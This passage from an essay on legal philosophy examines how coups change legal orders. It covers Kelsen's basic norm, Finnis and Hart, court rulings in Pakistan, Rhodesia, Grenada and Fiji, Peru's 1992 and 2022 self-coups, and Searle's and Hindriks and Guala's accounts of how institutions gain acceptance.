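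Kelsen's test can be useful even though its boundary is vague, because in most countries in most years it is clear which constitution is effective. But the answer is likely to be unclear in the weeks after a coup, when people need the test most. A court may then have to decide, for example, what to do with a man arrested for breaking the curfew.

It is also unclear who should decide whether the colonels' constitution is effective. Kelsen argued in another context that the law contains no directly evident facts, only facts that a competent authority has established by a prescribed procedure. Someone who says that a man has committed a theft is giving an opinion until a court finds that he did. But the court competent under o would have to find that its own competence had ended, and the court competent under n owes its existence to the colonels. Kelsen thought international law gives this task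 to other states when a new state seeks recognition, but those states may disagree.

Suppose that the army obeys the colonels, most of the provinces obey parliament, and each side claims the whole country. Jones and Sergot's logic can represent both institutions at once, but for most of his career Kelsen thought that two independent legal orders could not both be valid, because a person cannot be obliged both to do something and not to do it. Spagnolo explains that a lawyer therefore had to adopt the standpoint of one order and exclude the other. In *General Theory of Norms*, published after his death, Kelsen accepted that two valid systems can conflict. He did not work out the consequences for his theory, but the later view seems to fit a civil war better.

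Some critics also suspect that Kelsen's account is circular, because lawyers need the basic norm to tell which norms belong to the legal order but have to look at those norms to identify the basic norm. Spagnolo replies that they can start with a rough picture of which commands officials enforce and people obey, and then refine it by tracing where each command gets its authority. He concedes that this requires some preliminary way of telling which norms belong together, such as a common territory or common courts, and that Kelsen does not name one. This gap is minor in a stable country, but after a coup two sets of officials may enforce different commands in the same territory, so a common territory does not show which commands belong together.

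### Description or instruction

Several judges have relied on Kelsen to explain why they had to accept a new regime. According to Kirkby's *Inventing Necessity*, a chief justice of Pakistan turned Kelsen's conceptual analysis of revolutions into a practical test of whether a new constitution is lawful. Kelsen had not intended his theory to bind anybody. Harris notes that the legal theorist Julius Stone suggested Kelsen thought the propositions of the pure theory bound judges as legal norms do. Kelsen, Harris adds, rejected this as a "foolish opinion". He held that a legal scientist describes the law without approving or disapproving of it.

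Part of the trouble comes from the word "valid". Harris complains that Kelsen slides from one sense of the word to another, and his notes distinguish four, which can be put roughly as follows:

- **Authorised:** somebody made the norm in the way that a higher norm prescribes.
- **Systematic:** lawyers can interpret the norm as part of a consistent legal order.
- **Effective:** people by and large apply and obey the norm.
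- **Morally binding:** people have a moral reason to follow the norm.

After a successful coup, the colonels' curfew may be valid in all of these senses except the moral one. Kelsen's basic norm concerns the systematic sense. It lets us describe the decrees, arrests and judgments as parts of one legal order. But a judge who has to sentence a man arrested under the curfew must still decide whether to take part in that order.

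Unlike a historian's description, her ruling also affects whether the curfew is effective. A norm is effective partly because courts apply it, so the judge helps make the colonels' constitution effective if she convicts the man, and she and her colleagues weaken it if they refuse. Harris reports that the lawyer R. W. M. Dias even suggested that judges in Rhodesia who held out on grounds of morality or justice might have forced the new basic norm to include the principle they were defending. How much difference a court can make depends on how much the new rulers need it.

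Kelsen's appeal to international law makes it harder for him to claim that he is only describing law. Harris points out that if international law validated every effective constitution, and national courts were subordinate to it, judges would have direct authority to presuppose the new basic norm after a successful revolution. Kelsen can therefore answer the charge that he derives norms from facts, but only by moving closer to telling judges to accept the new basic norm, as some judges thought his work did.

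### Does a broken chain of authority end a legal system?

For Kelsen, as Spagnolo explains, a legal order remains the same as long as it has the same basic norm. Leaving international law aside, an authorised change to the constitution preserves the order, while a successful unauthorised change always replaces all of it. The same police officers may patrol the capital afterwards, but their authority comes from the new order. In an early work quoted in Vilanova's *Teoria Jurídica da Revolução*, Kelsen wrote that someone who looks only at facts will always find evolution, and that the concept of revolution concerns a break between two incompatible systems of norms.

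The legal philosopher John Finnis argued that norms can outlast the source of their authority. For example, a ministry's regulations can remain in force after the ministry is dissolved. He objected that Kelsen does not distinguish between a norm that now gives someone the power to make law and one that did so in the past but no longer exists. Finnis proposed the principle that a valid norm remains valid until it expires on its own terms or someone repeals it under the repeal rules then in force. Spagnolo thinks Kelsen's theory can simply adopt this principle for changes within a legal order.

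The principle has more radical consequences after a coup. Finnis (2011) recalled his interest in Kelsen's view that a revolution ends the validity of norms, even when it is a coup intended to preserve them. If colonels seize power to protect the existing statutes from a reckless parliament, Kelsen has to say that those statutes lost their original validity when the coup succeeded and received a new one. On Finnis's principle, the traffic code remains in force because nobody has repealed it. This is closer to how people usually think, and it does not require the colonels to have validated thousands of statutes they have never read.

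But nobody has lawfully repealed the old constitution either. On Finnis's principle alone, it would remain valid along with the traffic code, and parliament would still be the legislature. The principle doesn't explain why the constitution loses its validity when the traffic code does not. Kelsen's explanation is that the constitution is no longer effective. A critic who rejects this needs a moral or political reason for treating the constitution differently.

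Finnis concluded that a break in the chain of authority does not by itself end a legal system, which remains the same system as long as the society it orders remains the same society. McIntosh's *Continuity and Discontinuity of Law*, a reply to Finnis, describes how Grenada's People's Revolutionary Government overthrew the elected government in March 1979, suspended the 1974 constitution and replaced it for the time being with a series of proclamations. If the proclamations became effective, Kelsen's national account implies that Grenada had a new legal order. On Finnis's view, the same Grenadian legal system could survive the break. If a later government restored the suspended constitution without using the revolutionary government's procedures, Kelsen would count this as a second revolution, while Finnis could see it as the same system recovering.

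Finnis and Raz also pointed to the opposite case, in which one legal system becomes two although nobody has broken the chain of authority. The British Parliament gave colonies their independence by statute. The authority of a former colony's laws can therefore be traced back to the British constitution, so on Kelsen's test the two countries still have one basic norm and one legal order. Some British lawyers did follow the chain this far. Harris cites Lord Sankey, who accepted in 1935 that Parliament could, in theory, repeal its promise not to legislate for the dominions without their consent. But lawyers in an independent country do not usually understand their own law this way.

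In a later essay, Harris tried to rescue Kelsen's account by suggesting that lawyers need not trace the chain back to its start. They can stop at any past constitution that allows them to regard all the present laws as binding, such as the one their country adopted at independence. Spagnolo replies that Kelsen introduces a basic norm only where no further authorisation exists. He also objects that the suggestion leaves lawyers free to go further back, and so arrive at a single order again. Harris's version seems better than the original, but it gives up the idea that lawyers can find the start of a legal order by following authorisations alone.

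Kelsen accepted one case in which an authorised change ends a legal order. He held that Austrian law merged into German law by constitutional means in 1938, yet he treated the Austrian order as having ended. Spagnolo finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of Kelsen's theory and notes that Kelsen never explains it.

Other critics point to changes that are unauthorised but slow. Raz imagines courts that start without the power to make law and gradually acquire it by custom. If the first constitution did not allow for lawmaking by custom, Kelsen has to call this a revolution, although nobody could date it. Kelsen could reply that his concept concerns only where norms get their authority, and that historians may use a different one. This reply answers the complaint that the result sounds strange, but it also means his test cannot show whether a country has the same legal system in the sense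 that matters to the people who live there.

Judges can also change a constitution by how they interpret it. The political scientist Alec Stone Sweet called some landmark judgments "juridical coups d'état" because the courts had given themselves powers the founders had not intended. Schilling, in *Alec Stone Sweet's "Juridical Coup d'État" Revisited*, denies that the German and French examples were revolutions in Kelsen's sense. He argues that Kelsen uses the "manner" of a change to mean its form, and that these courts acted in the prescribed form by deciding cases. A legal system that makes a court's decisions final has to accept its mistakes as law. But Spagnolo quotes a passage in which Kelsen speaks of "a revolutionary change of the constitution" when the highest court upholds an unconstitutional statute and the statute becomes effective. Kelsen seems not to have had a settled view. If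 he always treated a final court's errors as authorised, the constitution would in effect allow any decision of its highest court that became effective.

Some constitutions may really allow any seizure of power that succeeds. The legal historian Tony Honoré cites a Roman practice under which whoever the army and the Senate proclaimed was emperor, even if he had murdered the last one. This practice worked like the thirty-day rule, so on Kelsen's account even a succession by murder was not a revolution.

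### Hart's rule of recognition

Hart agreed with Kelsen that the ultimate criteria of legal validity cannot be valid in the way a statute is, but saw no need to presuppose anything. In *The Concept of Law* he argued that officials, especially judges, share a practice of identifying law by certain criteria, such as enactment by parliament, and treat those criteria as the correct standard for everyone in their position. He called this the rule of recognition, and whether it exists is a question of fact.

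Harris quotes two conditions that Hart considered together enough for a legal system to exist. People must generally obey the rules that are valid by the system's ultimate criteria, and officials must accept the rules that set those criteria, along with the rules for changing and applying the law, "as common public standards of official behaviour". Ordinary citizens can obey out of fear, but officials must do more than that.

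Kelsen judges effectiveness by the conduct of officials and everyone else together, whereas Hart sets a separate condition for each. Suppose a week after the coup nobody goes out at night because of the tanks at the crossroads, but the judges still refuse to apply the colonels' decrees and the tax office still follows parliament's last budget. On Hart's account the colonels' legal system does not exist yet, because the officials have not accepted its criteria of legal validity, though a lawyer who looked only at the empty streets might conclude that the colonels' constitution was already effective. Hart's test is also easier to apply when the colonels have kept most of the old laws, since a judge who cites a decree as her authority shows which criteria she accepts.

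The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Hart's theory as the kind of explanation that Kelsen's theory invites. Once the basic norm depends on what people actually do, one may as well describe the practice and drop the presupposition. Hart thought it obscure to speak of assuming the validity of the ultimate rule. Harris defends Kelsen against this criticism, arguing that he meant validity in the systematic sense, which does not require a higher norm. Kelsen and Hart can both be right, since a practice among officials may explain which criteria lawyers use, while the presupposition makes explicit what they assume when they call the results binding. But neither theory gives the exiled lawyer a reason to accept the colonels' law, and Hart's rule of recognition shows only that the officials have accepted it.

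A practice can also divide in a way that the basic norm, as a presupposition in a lawyer's reasoning, does not. Hart's example is from South Africa, where in 1952 the highest court held that a statute removing Coloured voters from the common electoral roll was invalid because parliament had not used the special procedure that the constitution required. Parliament then created a court of its own members with the power to overrule such judgments. The new court reversed the decision, but the ordinary courts held that the new court was not lawful. Hart remarks that this could have gone on without end if the government had not given up the attempt. For a time, the legislature and the judges used different criteria for what counted as law, although they still agreed on almost everything else and the legal system continued to function.

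A revolution can extend this kind of disagreement to the whole government. Hart also describes enemy occupation and the collapse of public order as ways in which a legal system can break down, and accepts that there may be intermediate stages when there is no definite answer to whether the system still exists. In the week after the colonels' coup, a judge may find that half of her colleagues follow parliament and the other half follow the decrees. Since the rule of recognition is a practice that officials share, there may be no rule for her to find. Whichever way she decides, she adds to one of the two practices, and her authority to decide the question may depend on whether other officials accept it afterwards. Hart thought this was true ("all that succeeds is success") whenever courts settle a fundamental constitutional question that nobody had foreseen.

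## Courts that had to judge a successful coup

Judges in Pakistan, Uganda, Rhodesia and Fiji, among other places, have had to rule on whether a seizure of power replaced the constitution, and their own authority depended on the answer. If a judge appointed under the old constitution rules that it has ended, she seems to end her own appointment. A judge appointed by the new regime can hardly rule that its constitution is void, because she would then not be a judge.

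Usurpers often keep the old courts open. In August 2000 Fiji's military-backed government issued a decree that "re-established" the country's courts and kept the sitting judges in their posts. The Court of Appeal of Fiji noted in *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad* (2001) that judges who had already sworn an oath did not have to swear the new one, which omitted the promise to uphold the constitution.

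Judges have disagreed about whether a court in this position can decide the question. In Rhodesia, Judge Fieldsend held that a court cannot investigate whether the constitution that created it has disappeared, because the court has no existence apart from that constitution. The Fijian judges declined to discuss the theoretical basis of their jurisdiction, but thought they had a duty to decide. They added that the government had accepted the court's survival by keeping it open and appealing to it.

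### Pakistan and Uganda: the test of success

In October 1958 Pakistan's president, Iskander Mirza, annulled the two-year-old constitution, dissolved the legislature and imposed martial law. Peftinas notes that the Supreme Court heard *State v. Dosso* six days later. A council of tribal elders had convicted Dosso of murder under a colonial regulation, and a lower court had held that the regulation breached the constitution's guarantee of equality. If the constitution was no longer in force, Dosso had lost that guarantee.

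Chief Justice Muhammad Munir defined a revolution as any abrupt political change that the constitution does not contemplate. Citing Kelsen, he reasoned that a revolution destroys the constitution, and that the test of whether this has happened is "the efficacy of the change". The court found that the president's order keeping most existing laws in force was now the source of law, and it upheld the regulation.

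The court gave judgment on 27 October, less than three weeks after the coup. That night General Ayub Khan, whom Mirza had put in charge of martial law, forced Mirza out. Martial law continued under Ayub, so the judges had not been wrong about the regime, but when they ruled they had little evidence of how stable it was.

The Supreme Court overruled *Dosso* in *Asma Jilani v. Government of the Punjab* (1972). Asma Jilani had challenged her father's detention under the martial law of General Yahya Khan, who took over from Ayub in 1969. Yahya had resigned in December 1971, so he could no longer dismiss the judges when they ruled. The court held that Munir had wrongly turned a theory about law into a rule for deciding cases, and that Yahya had been a usurper. It upheld some of his government's acts on grounds of necessity.

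Five years later, General Zia-ul-Haq seized power. In *Begum Nusrat Bhutto v. Chief of Army Staff* (1977), the Supreme Court again declined to uphold a coup merely because it had succeeded, but it upheld Zia's rule as necessary and even allowed him to amend the constitution. Overruling *Dosso* had changed the judges' reasoning but did not stop them from accepting the next coup.

In February 1966, Ugandan Prime Minister Milton Obote announced that he had taken over all the powers of government. A new constitution followed within weeks. Michael Matovu, a chief whom the government had detained, applied to the High Court for his release, and the judges considered whether the new constitution was valid. In *Uganda v. Commissioner of Prisons, ex parte Matovu*, Chief Justice Udo Udoma held that a "victorious revolution" had abolished the 1962 constitution, and said that the government was well established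 and had no rival. Obote replaced the 1966 constitution in 1967, and his army commander, Idi Amin, overthrew him in 1971.

### Rhodesia: a regime with a rival abroad

The white minority government of Ian Smith declared Rhodesia independent of Britain on 11 November 1965 and issued its own constitution. The British-appointed Governor dismissed the ministers but asked everyone, expressly including judges, to continue their normal work. Britain then passed legislation denying the Rhodesian legislature any power to make law. Britain relied on negotiation and sanctions and did not use force.

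Smith's government kept the judges after they refused to swear loyalty to its constitution. Hopton (1978), in *Grundnorm and Constitution*, presumes that the government did this because it wanted respectability. The judges had to decide whether the government could lawfully detain Daniel Madzimbamuto. He was first detained under an order made before the declaration. The emergency that order depended on had since expired, and the government had renewed his detention under the new constitution.

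The government's lawyers argued that an old legal order loses its validity once power has in fact passed to a new one. In September 1966 the High Court rejected this argument because Britain was still sovereign, but it upheld the detention on a second argument, that courts had to enforce some of the regime's laws to avoid a legal vacuum.

The appeal judges divided in January 1968. Chief Justice Beadle thought that the regime governed in fact but that nobody could yet predict whether sanctions would bring it down. He concluded that it could do whatever the lawful government could have done under the 1961 constitution. Fieldsend rejected this compromise. He thought the regime did not have de facto control of the whole government, since it did not control the judges. He would have enforced only measures that were needed for public order, did not infringe people's rights under the 1961 constitution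 and did not advance the usurpation.

All the judges agreed that this detention was invalid because the minister had not reconsidered whether it was still needed. The regime complied by making new detention orders that met the court's criteria, including one that kept Madzimbamuto in detention although he had won his appeal.

Stella Madzimbamuto appealed her husband's case to the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for Rhodesia under British law. In *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke* (1968), the majority held that the regime was unlawful. Lord Reid accepted that many governments now universally recognised began with a coup, and he did not dispute the results in *Dosso* and *Matovu*. But he distinguished Rhodesia because Britain was still trying to regain control. He reasoned that if the usurper were already the lawful ruler, the ousted government would be opposing the lawful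 ruler by asserting its own right.

The majority also rejected the necessity argument. It read the British legislation as leaving nobody in Rhodesia with the power to make law, however badly a law was needed. Lord Pearce dissented on this point, relying on the Governor's request that people continue their normal tasks, which judges could not do if they had to ignore every new regulation. *When and why does the Grundnorm Change?* explains in a note that he read the legislation as nullifying only acts that claimed to exercise powers under the 1961 constitution, so courts could still recognise some of the regime's other acts. To be recognised, an act had to serve the ordinary running of the state, leave citizens' rights under the lawful constitution unimpaired, and not directly help the usurpation.

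The Privy Council's ruling did not free Madzimbamuto, and it had little lasting effect in Rhodesia. The Press' *Rhodesian Judges In A Dilemma* (1968) reported that the High Court suspended all criminal trials while it considered the consequences. In September the Rhodesian appeal judges replied in *R. v. Ndhlovu*. Beadle, who in January had found the outcome unpredictable, now thought he could predict "with certainty" that sanctions would fail, and he treated the 1965 constitution as valid. Lord Reid's reasoning had made this argument possible, since it appeared to make the law depend on Britain's prospects of success.

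The judges had already faced a more direct test in March 1968, when the Queen reprieved three Africans whom Rhodesian courts had sentenced to death. The Rhodesian judges held that the power of mercy now belonged to the regime, which hanged the three men on 6 March. The judges Fieldsend and Young resigned. Hopton argues that the judges who remained, especially Beadle, misused Kelsen's theory to conceal a political choice from observers and perhaps from themselves.

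Sanctions alone did not bring down the regime, so Beadle's prediction was literally correct. But after years of guerrilla war Rhodesia returned to British authority in December 1979 and became independent as Zimbabwe in 1980.

### Two kinds of necessity

Judges in these cases used "necessity" to make two different arguments. The High Court of Rhodesia and Lord Pearce used it to recognise routine acts of an unlawful government so that ordinary life could continue. In other cases, judges have used it to excuse unconstitutional emergency action on the ground that it protects the constitution or the state.

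Maurice Bishop took power in Grenada in 1979, and his regime set up its own High Court. In 1983 Bishop and several ministers were killed, and soldiers ruled until an American-led invasion removed them. Prosecutors charged the military leaders with murder, and the defendants argued that the High Court did not lawfully exist and so could not try them.

In *Mitchell v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (1986), Grenada's Court of Appeal held that necessity made the High Court temporarily valid until the government restored the constitutional one. Judge Haynes set out five conditions for unconstitutional action of this kind:

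- An emergency that the constitution does not provide for requires immediate action to protect a vital function of the state.
- Nobody has another reasonable course available.
- The action does no more than peace, order and good government require.
- It does not impair citizens' just rights under the constitution.
- Its sole purpose and effect is not to strengthen the revolution.

Haynes added that the validation lasts only as long as the emergency. Under his conditions, the old constitution stays in force throughout, and the new ruler gains no general power to make law. Zia's power to amend Pakistan's constitution would not meet these conditions.

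### Fiji: do the people accept the new order?

On 19 May 2000 George Speight and armed men stormed Fiji's parliament and took the prime minister, Mahendra Chaudhry, and most of his cabinet hostage. Ten days later the police commissioner told the president that his force could no longer guarantee the nation's security, and the military commander, Frank Bainimarama, told him that the 1997 constitution provided no way to resolve the crisis. That evening Bainimarama assumed executive authority and issued a decree abolishing the constitution.

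Bainimarama installed a civilian government in July, and Speight released the last hostages on 14 July under an agreement that promised him immunity. The military later arrested him, saying that his group had not surrendered all its weapons. The elected government did not return to office.

Chandrika Prasad, a citizen who had held no office under Fiji's 1997 constitution, asked the High Court to declare that the constitution was still in force. Judge Gates agreed in November 2000. He held that necessity could justify curfews, roadblocks and the measures that ended the hostage crisis, but not replacing the constitution. He also found that Bainimarama had not really wanted to remove it. In *The sad death of Fiji's 1997 Constitution*, Fraenkel (2025) calls this finding "a generous interpretation".

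The government appealed, and the Court of Appeal had affidavits that Gates had not seen. It found that Bainimarama did want to abolish the constitution. If he had only suspended it, necessity could have justified his actions until the crisis passed. Since he had tried to create a new legal order, the court had to decide whether he had succeeded.

The judges had several earlier tests to choose from. In Grenada, Haynes had set four conditions for a revolutionary government: it had to be firmly established with no rival, people had to obey it, they had to obey because they accepted it and not out of fear, and it must not appear oppressive and undemocratic. In *Mokotso v. King Moshoeshoe II* (1989), the chief justice of Lesotho required only the first two. Another Lesotho judge later remarked that Haynes's other conditions could not be reconciled with the facts of history.

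The Fijian judges kept Haynes's third condition but thought the fourth probably concerned a regime's legitimacy rather than its legality. They required the government to prove its case to a high standard and assessed the situation as it stood on the date of the hearing. The government failed on two points.

First, the regime had a rival, although nobody was fighting it. The Court of Appeal did not require a rival to have soldiers. The ousted coalition said that it still had the support of at least 44 of the 71 members of the House of Representatives and was ready to resume office, and its members had started two lawsuits.

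Second, the government had not proved that people accepted it. Its witnesses were almost all officials, who testified that the administration was working normally. The judges gave this little weight, because tax and land officials had continued to apply the old laws. Prasad's side filed five volumes of affidavits from trade unions, religious bodies, lawyers and women's organisations. Some of the affidavits described how emergency regulations prevented protest. Officials had revoked a permit for a peace rally less than 48 hours before its start, and had forbidden civil servants to wear blue in support of a return to parliamentary democracy.

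These affidavits came from organisations that chose to oppose the government, so they did not measure opinion across the country. The court did not need such a measure, because it held only that the government had failed to prove acceptance. Proving it was almost impossible while the government's own regulations made silence ambiguous.

On 1 March 2001 the court declared that the 1997 constitution remained the supreme law. It also adopted Lord Pearce's three limits, so acts needed for the ordinary running of the state since the coup could stand. The government had promised to do its best to return to constitutional rule if it lost the case, and it complied in part. The president never recalled the old parliament or returned Chaudhry to office, but voters elected a new parliament in August.

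### Three tests applied to the same coup

The tests diverge widely when applied to the events in Fiji. The table applies each one separately to the situation in early 2001. The effectiveness column uses the test from *Dosso*, and the other columns use the conditions that the Fijian judges took or adapted from earlier cases.

| What Bainimarama or his successors did | Effectiveness | Necessity | Acquiescence by the people |
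|---|---|---|---|
| Curfews and roadblocks during the hostage crisis | Valid | Valid while the emergency lasted | Void |
| The decree abolishing the constitution | Valid | Void | Void |
| The civilian government's rule after the crisis | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful, but could become lawful |

The first column is the most open to dispute. The civilian government controlled the administration, soldiers had put down a mutiny in November, and no armed group opposed it. Munir would probably have found the change effective. Lord Reid might not have, because the ousted government was still asserting its right to govern, although it was doing so in the courts and without another state's backing.

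The longer a usurper holds power, the stronger his case under effectiveness and usually under acquiescence, but the weaker his case under necessity, because the emergency that excused him recedes. In the model with two institutions, necessity adds an unwritten exception to the old order o, so it cannot bring the new order n into force. Effectiveness and acquiescence are ways of choosing between o and n, the first based on whether people obey and the second also on why they obey.

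A court that recognises a new regime can validate its decrees back to the day of the coup. After the 1977 coup in the Seychelles, a taxpayer refused to pay under the new regime's decrees. In 1981 the Court of Appeal held that the people had accepted the regime, and that this made its decrees valid from the beginning. Someone who refused to pay in the week of the first decree might therefore have been right about the law at the time and still have owed the money four years later.

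The judges in Fiji needed all three tests. They used acquiescence to decide which constitution was in force, and the two kinds of necessity to decide which acts could still be valid under it. Without necessity, the curfews that helped to end the hostage crisis would have been void, along with the ordinary business of government. The judges also needed acquiescence, because necessity alone would have given them no way to recognise a new constitution, even one that everyone had come to accept.

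### Fiji again, 2006 to 2025

Bainimarama seized power a second time in December 2006. At first he claimed to be acting within the 1997 constitution, and his lawyers relied on the president's reserve powers and on necessity. On 9 April 2009 the Court of Appeal rejected both arguments in *Qarase v Bainimarama* (2009). The next day the president abolished the constitution and dismissed every judge and magistrate by decree. The courts reopened within days under another decree.

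The government then rejected a draft constitution from a commission it had appointed, wrote its own and brought it into force by decree in September 2013. Bainimarama won two elections under the new constitution, narrowly lost a third in 2022 and gave up power peacefully.

In March 2025 the new government narrowly failed to win the three-quarters majority in parliament that it needed to make the constitution easier to amend. It asked the Supreme Court for an opinion, including on whether the 1997 constitution was still in force. This put the judges in the second of the two awkward positions. Their power to give such opinions came from the 2013 constitution, so they had no power to answer unless they recognised it. Fraenkel thinks this left them little choice.

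The Supreme Court of Fiji (2025) held on 29 August that the 2013 constitution was legally effective. According to The Fiji Times' *2013 Constitution was not lawfully enacted*, the judges also reaffirmed that nobody had lawfully abolished the 1997 constitution, but found that "events have moved on". The factors they considered in recognising the 2013 constitution included how long it had operated, whether people obeyed it and had arranged their affairs around it, whether there had been elections, the risk of disorder if the court refused, how well it protected rights, and whether the people could amend it.

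The judges found their rule for choosing between constitutions in the common law, the judge-made law Fiji inherited from England. They said that this law had continued without a break since 1874 and that the rule lay outside both constitutions. Suber objects that officials who rely on obedience create a rule which then justifies itself, and this objection still has some force here. The common law reached the 2025 court through judges who had held their posts under the usurpers' arrangements for sixteen years. But the rule has one advantage over recognising whichever constitution the judges were appointed under, because it can in principle favour either constitution.

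The Fijian court also attached terms to its recognition of the 2013 constitution, which required three-quarters of all registered voters to approve an amendment. Fraenkel reports that the judges reduced this to a simple majority of those voting in a referendum. Earlier courts had treated recognition as a choice between the whole of the new constitution and the whole of the old, but the Fijian judges accepted the usurpers' constitution and made it easier for voters to change.

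### Do judges help coups succeed?

A decree is effective partly because courts enforce it, so a court that applies the test of effectiveness helps bring about the effectiveness it claims to observe. Fieldsend warned that nothing encourages instability more than rebels knowing that the existing judges will support them once they have seized power. He wrote that for a court to give way because it fears its ruling will fail was "merely to acquiesce in illegality".

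*Dosso* is the clearest example. Twenty days after the coup, there was almost no habit of obedience for the judges to observe, so their ruling was bound to be among the first evidence of one. The charge has much less force against the Fijian opinion of 2025, because Bainimarama had already lost office and recognition could not help him keep power. Future officers could still learn from it that a decree may become law if it lasts long enough. Haynes wanted to avoid that danger when he refused to treat a few years of control by force as sufficient.

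The effect of a refusal is harder to judge. The Rhodesian regime carried on after the Privy Council ruled against it, and Fiji's rulers responded to the 2009 judgment by dismissing the judges. Fiji's rulers did call an election after the 2001 ruling, but they had already promised to respect it. These outcomes suggest a court can influence a usurper who still wants its approval. The local judges in Rhodesia never refused outright, and nobody can know what would have happened if they all had.

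Defenders of recognition reply that refusing it harms people who had nothing to do with the coup, because their marriages and leases may also be void and the police may have no power to arrest a burglar. The High Court of Rhodesia had this in mind when it spoke of a legal vacuum. The murder trial in Grenada is a strong example, since treating the court as void would have benefited only the defendants.

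Lord Pearce's approach answers most of this reply, because a judge can enforce the lease without recognising the government. Acts that serve both the public and the regime are harder to judge. A tax decree may pay for both teachers and soldiers, and it is unclear whether it "directly" helps the usurpation. Judges would have to decide such cases one at a time, and until then taxpayers would not know whether they owed anything.

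The reply also depends on the assumption that recognition protects ordinary people, but the people before the courts in *Dosso*, *Matovu* and *Madzimbamuto* were prisoners. Recognising the new order took away Dosso's constitutional guarantee and, in Rhodesia, the Queen's power to spare three men.

Judges who refuse to serve a usurper can resign, as Fieldsend and Young did. But the Fijian judges pointed out that resignations let the usurper fill the courts with sympathisers. A judge who stays can still insist on proper procedure, as the Rhodesian appeal judges did when they held that the minister could not renew a detention without reconsidering whether it was needed. The regime made a new order that met this requirement, and Madzimbamuto remained in prison.

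## How control becomes accepted authority

On 5 April 1992 Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, announced that he was dissolving Congress. Pedro Castillo, also an elected president of Peru, made a similar announcement on 7 December 2022. Neither had the legal power to do so. Fujimori succeeded and remained president until 2000, while Congress removed Castillo within hours and he spent that night in custody. Both times, soldiers, ministers and civil servants had to choose whom to obey long before any court could rule.

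Castillo spoke on the day Congress was due to debate a third motion to remove him. He said he would govern by decree until voters had elected a new Congress with the power to draft a constitution. Andina's *Peru* (2022), from the state news agency, adds that he ordered a curfew from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. and placed the courts and the prosecution service "under reorganization". Article 134 of the constitution lets a president dissolve Congress only if it has censured or denied confidence to two cabinets, and this Congress had not. The Rio Times' *Peruvian armed forces reject coup d'état by leftist president Pedro Castillo* quotes the joint statement in which the armed forces and the police cited that article.

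Ministers began to resign, including the prime minister. Congress ignored the decree, met, and removed Castillo by 101 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. His own security guard arrested him on his way to the Mexican embassy. The vote to remove him may also have been defective. FIDH's *Peru*, a statement by an international federation of human rights groups, notes that Congress voted without giving him the hearing the constitution required. Officials nevertheless treated his decree as void and the vote as valid.

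For Kelsen, a failed revolution is a crime under the constitution that survives it. In November 2025 Peru's Supreme Court sentenced Castillo to 11 years, 5 months and 15 days in prison for conspiracy to commit rebellion, according to Vanguard's *Peru's ousted 'president of the poor' gets 11-year sentence for coup bid* (2025). De La Quintana and Torres (2026), in *El expresidente Pedro Castillo, condenado por conspiración para la rebelión*, report his reply that there had been no real violence and no successful coup. His defence rests partly on the coup's failure, but no court would have tried him if it had succeeded. An appeals chamber admitted the appeals in October 2026 but had not set a hearing date by mid-November, as Correo's *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado* (2026) reported.

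LatinNews attributes the different outcomes to the military, whose support Fujimori had been assured of and Castillo had not. According to press reports repeated by VOA, Castillo had quietly tried to find out whether military leaders would back him. Two cases cannot show that the army made the difference, and Fujimori was also popular in 1992. Even if LatinNews is right, that leaves unexplained why Fujimori's officers went along and Castillo's refused. An army is itself an institution, and a president has its support only while officers pass on his orders and soldiers carry them out. The constitution gave Fujimori's officers no more reason to help him close Congress than it gave Castillo's.

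### Power that comes from below

Searle, in *Language, Social Ontology and Political Power*, argues that political power depends on acceptance. A president's powers are rights, duties and authorisations, and he holds them only as long as people acknowledge them. Searle thinks it is almost a pun to speak of the "power" of both a president and a car engine, because an engine works whatever anyone thinks of it. He concludes that all political power, "though exercised from above, comes from below", in dictatorships as much as in democracies. Hitler and Stalin could never take their positions for granted, and constantly used rewards, punishments and terror to maintain them. In his view, communism in Europe and apartheid in South Africa collapsed mainly because large numbers of people withdrew their acceptance.

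Acceptance in this sense does not require approval. Searle, writing in 2002, noted that some Americans thought George W. Bush had become president illegitimately, but nearly all of them still recognised his powers and so had reasons to do things they did not want to do. He gives a smaller example from his own department. If he recognises a colleague as its chair and she asks him to join a committee, he has a reason to join, even if committees bore him and nobody will punish him for refusing.

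On this account, Peruvian officials accepted on the morning of 7 December 2022 that Castillo was president and had his ordinary powers, but not that his announcement dissolved Congress. In 1992 enough officials had treated Fujimori's announcement as dissolving Congress, although the constitution of the time gave him no such power either. In the terms of the colonels' coup, people followed the old order o in 2022 and the new order n in 1992.

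Searle's account describes the two outcomes correctly, but it would have been little help in predicting them. Searle does not say how many people have to accept a power, or which people. If the only sign that acceptance has gone is that the regime has fallen, the theory cannot explain the fall. It also does not explain why such collapses happen so fast. People in eastern Europe had presumably been losing faith in their governments for years, yet several of those governments fell within a few months in 1989. If acceptance were the sum of private opinions, authority should have declined just as slowly.

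Searle notes that individuals typically feel powerless because the authorities do not seem to depend on them. He thinks this is why revolutionaries work so hard to create shared identities, such as class consciousness or student solidarity. The feeling of powerlessness is usually accurate, because someone who stops obeying while everyone else continues does not weaken the government and may go to prison. Whether it makes sense to disobey therefore depends on what a person expects others to do.

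### Following a rule because others follow it

*Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala 2014) puts such expectations at the centre of its theory of institutions, which also includes Guala's claim that constitutive rules are a naming device. It begins with rules that exist only on paper, such as a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers. Nobody had tried to enforce it for a long time when ten ministers proposed to repeal it in 2010. In a less extreme case, the official speed limit on many North American highways is 65 miles an hour, but drivers do up to 75. The police fine everyone who goes well above 75, some of those around 75, and nobody who drives at 67. Drivers have a reason to stay under 75 and the police have a reason to leave them alone if they do, so the effective limit is about 75.

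Game theorists call such a situation an equilibrium because nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Many interactions have several equilibria. Everyone driving on the right is one and everyone driving on the left is another, because each driver does best to use the same side as the others.

Hindriks and Guala use two people and a piece of land to show how a rule can select an equilibrium. If both try to use the land, they fight and get 0 each. If both leave it alone, they get 1 each. If one uses it and the other stays away, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. Each would like to use the land, but not if the other is going to. They can avoid fights by letting whoever arrived first use it. If each is equally likely to arrive first, each gets 1.5 on average, compared with 1 if both always stayed away. Once both expect the rule to be followed, neither gains by breaking it.

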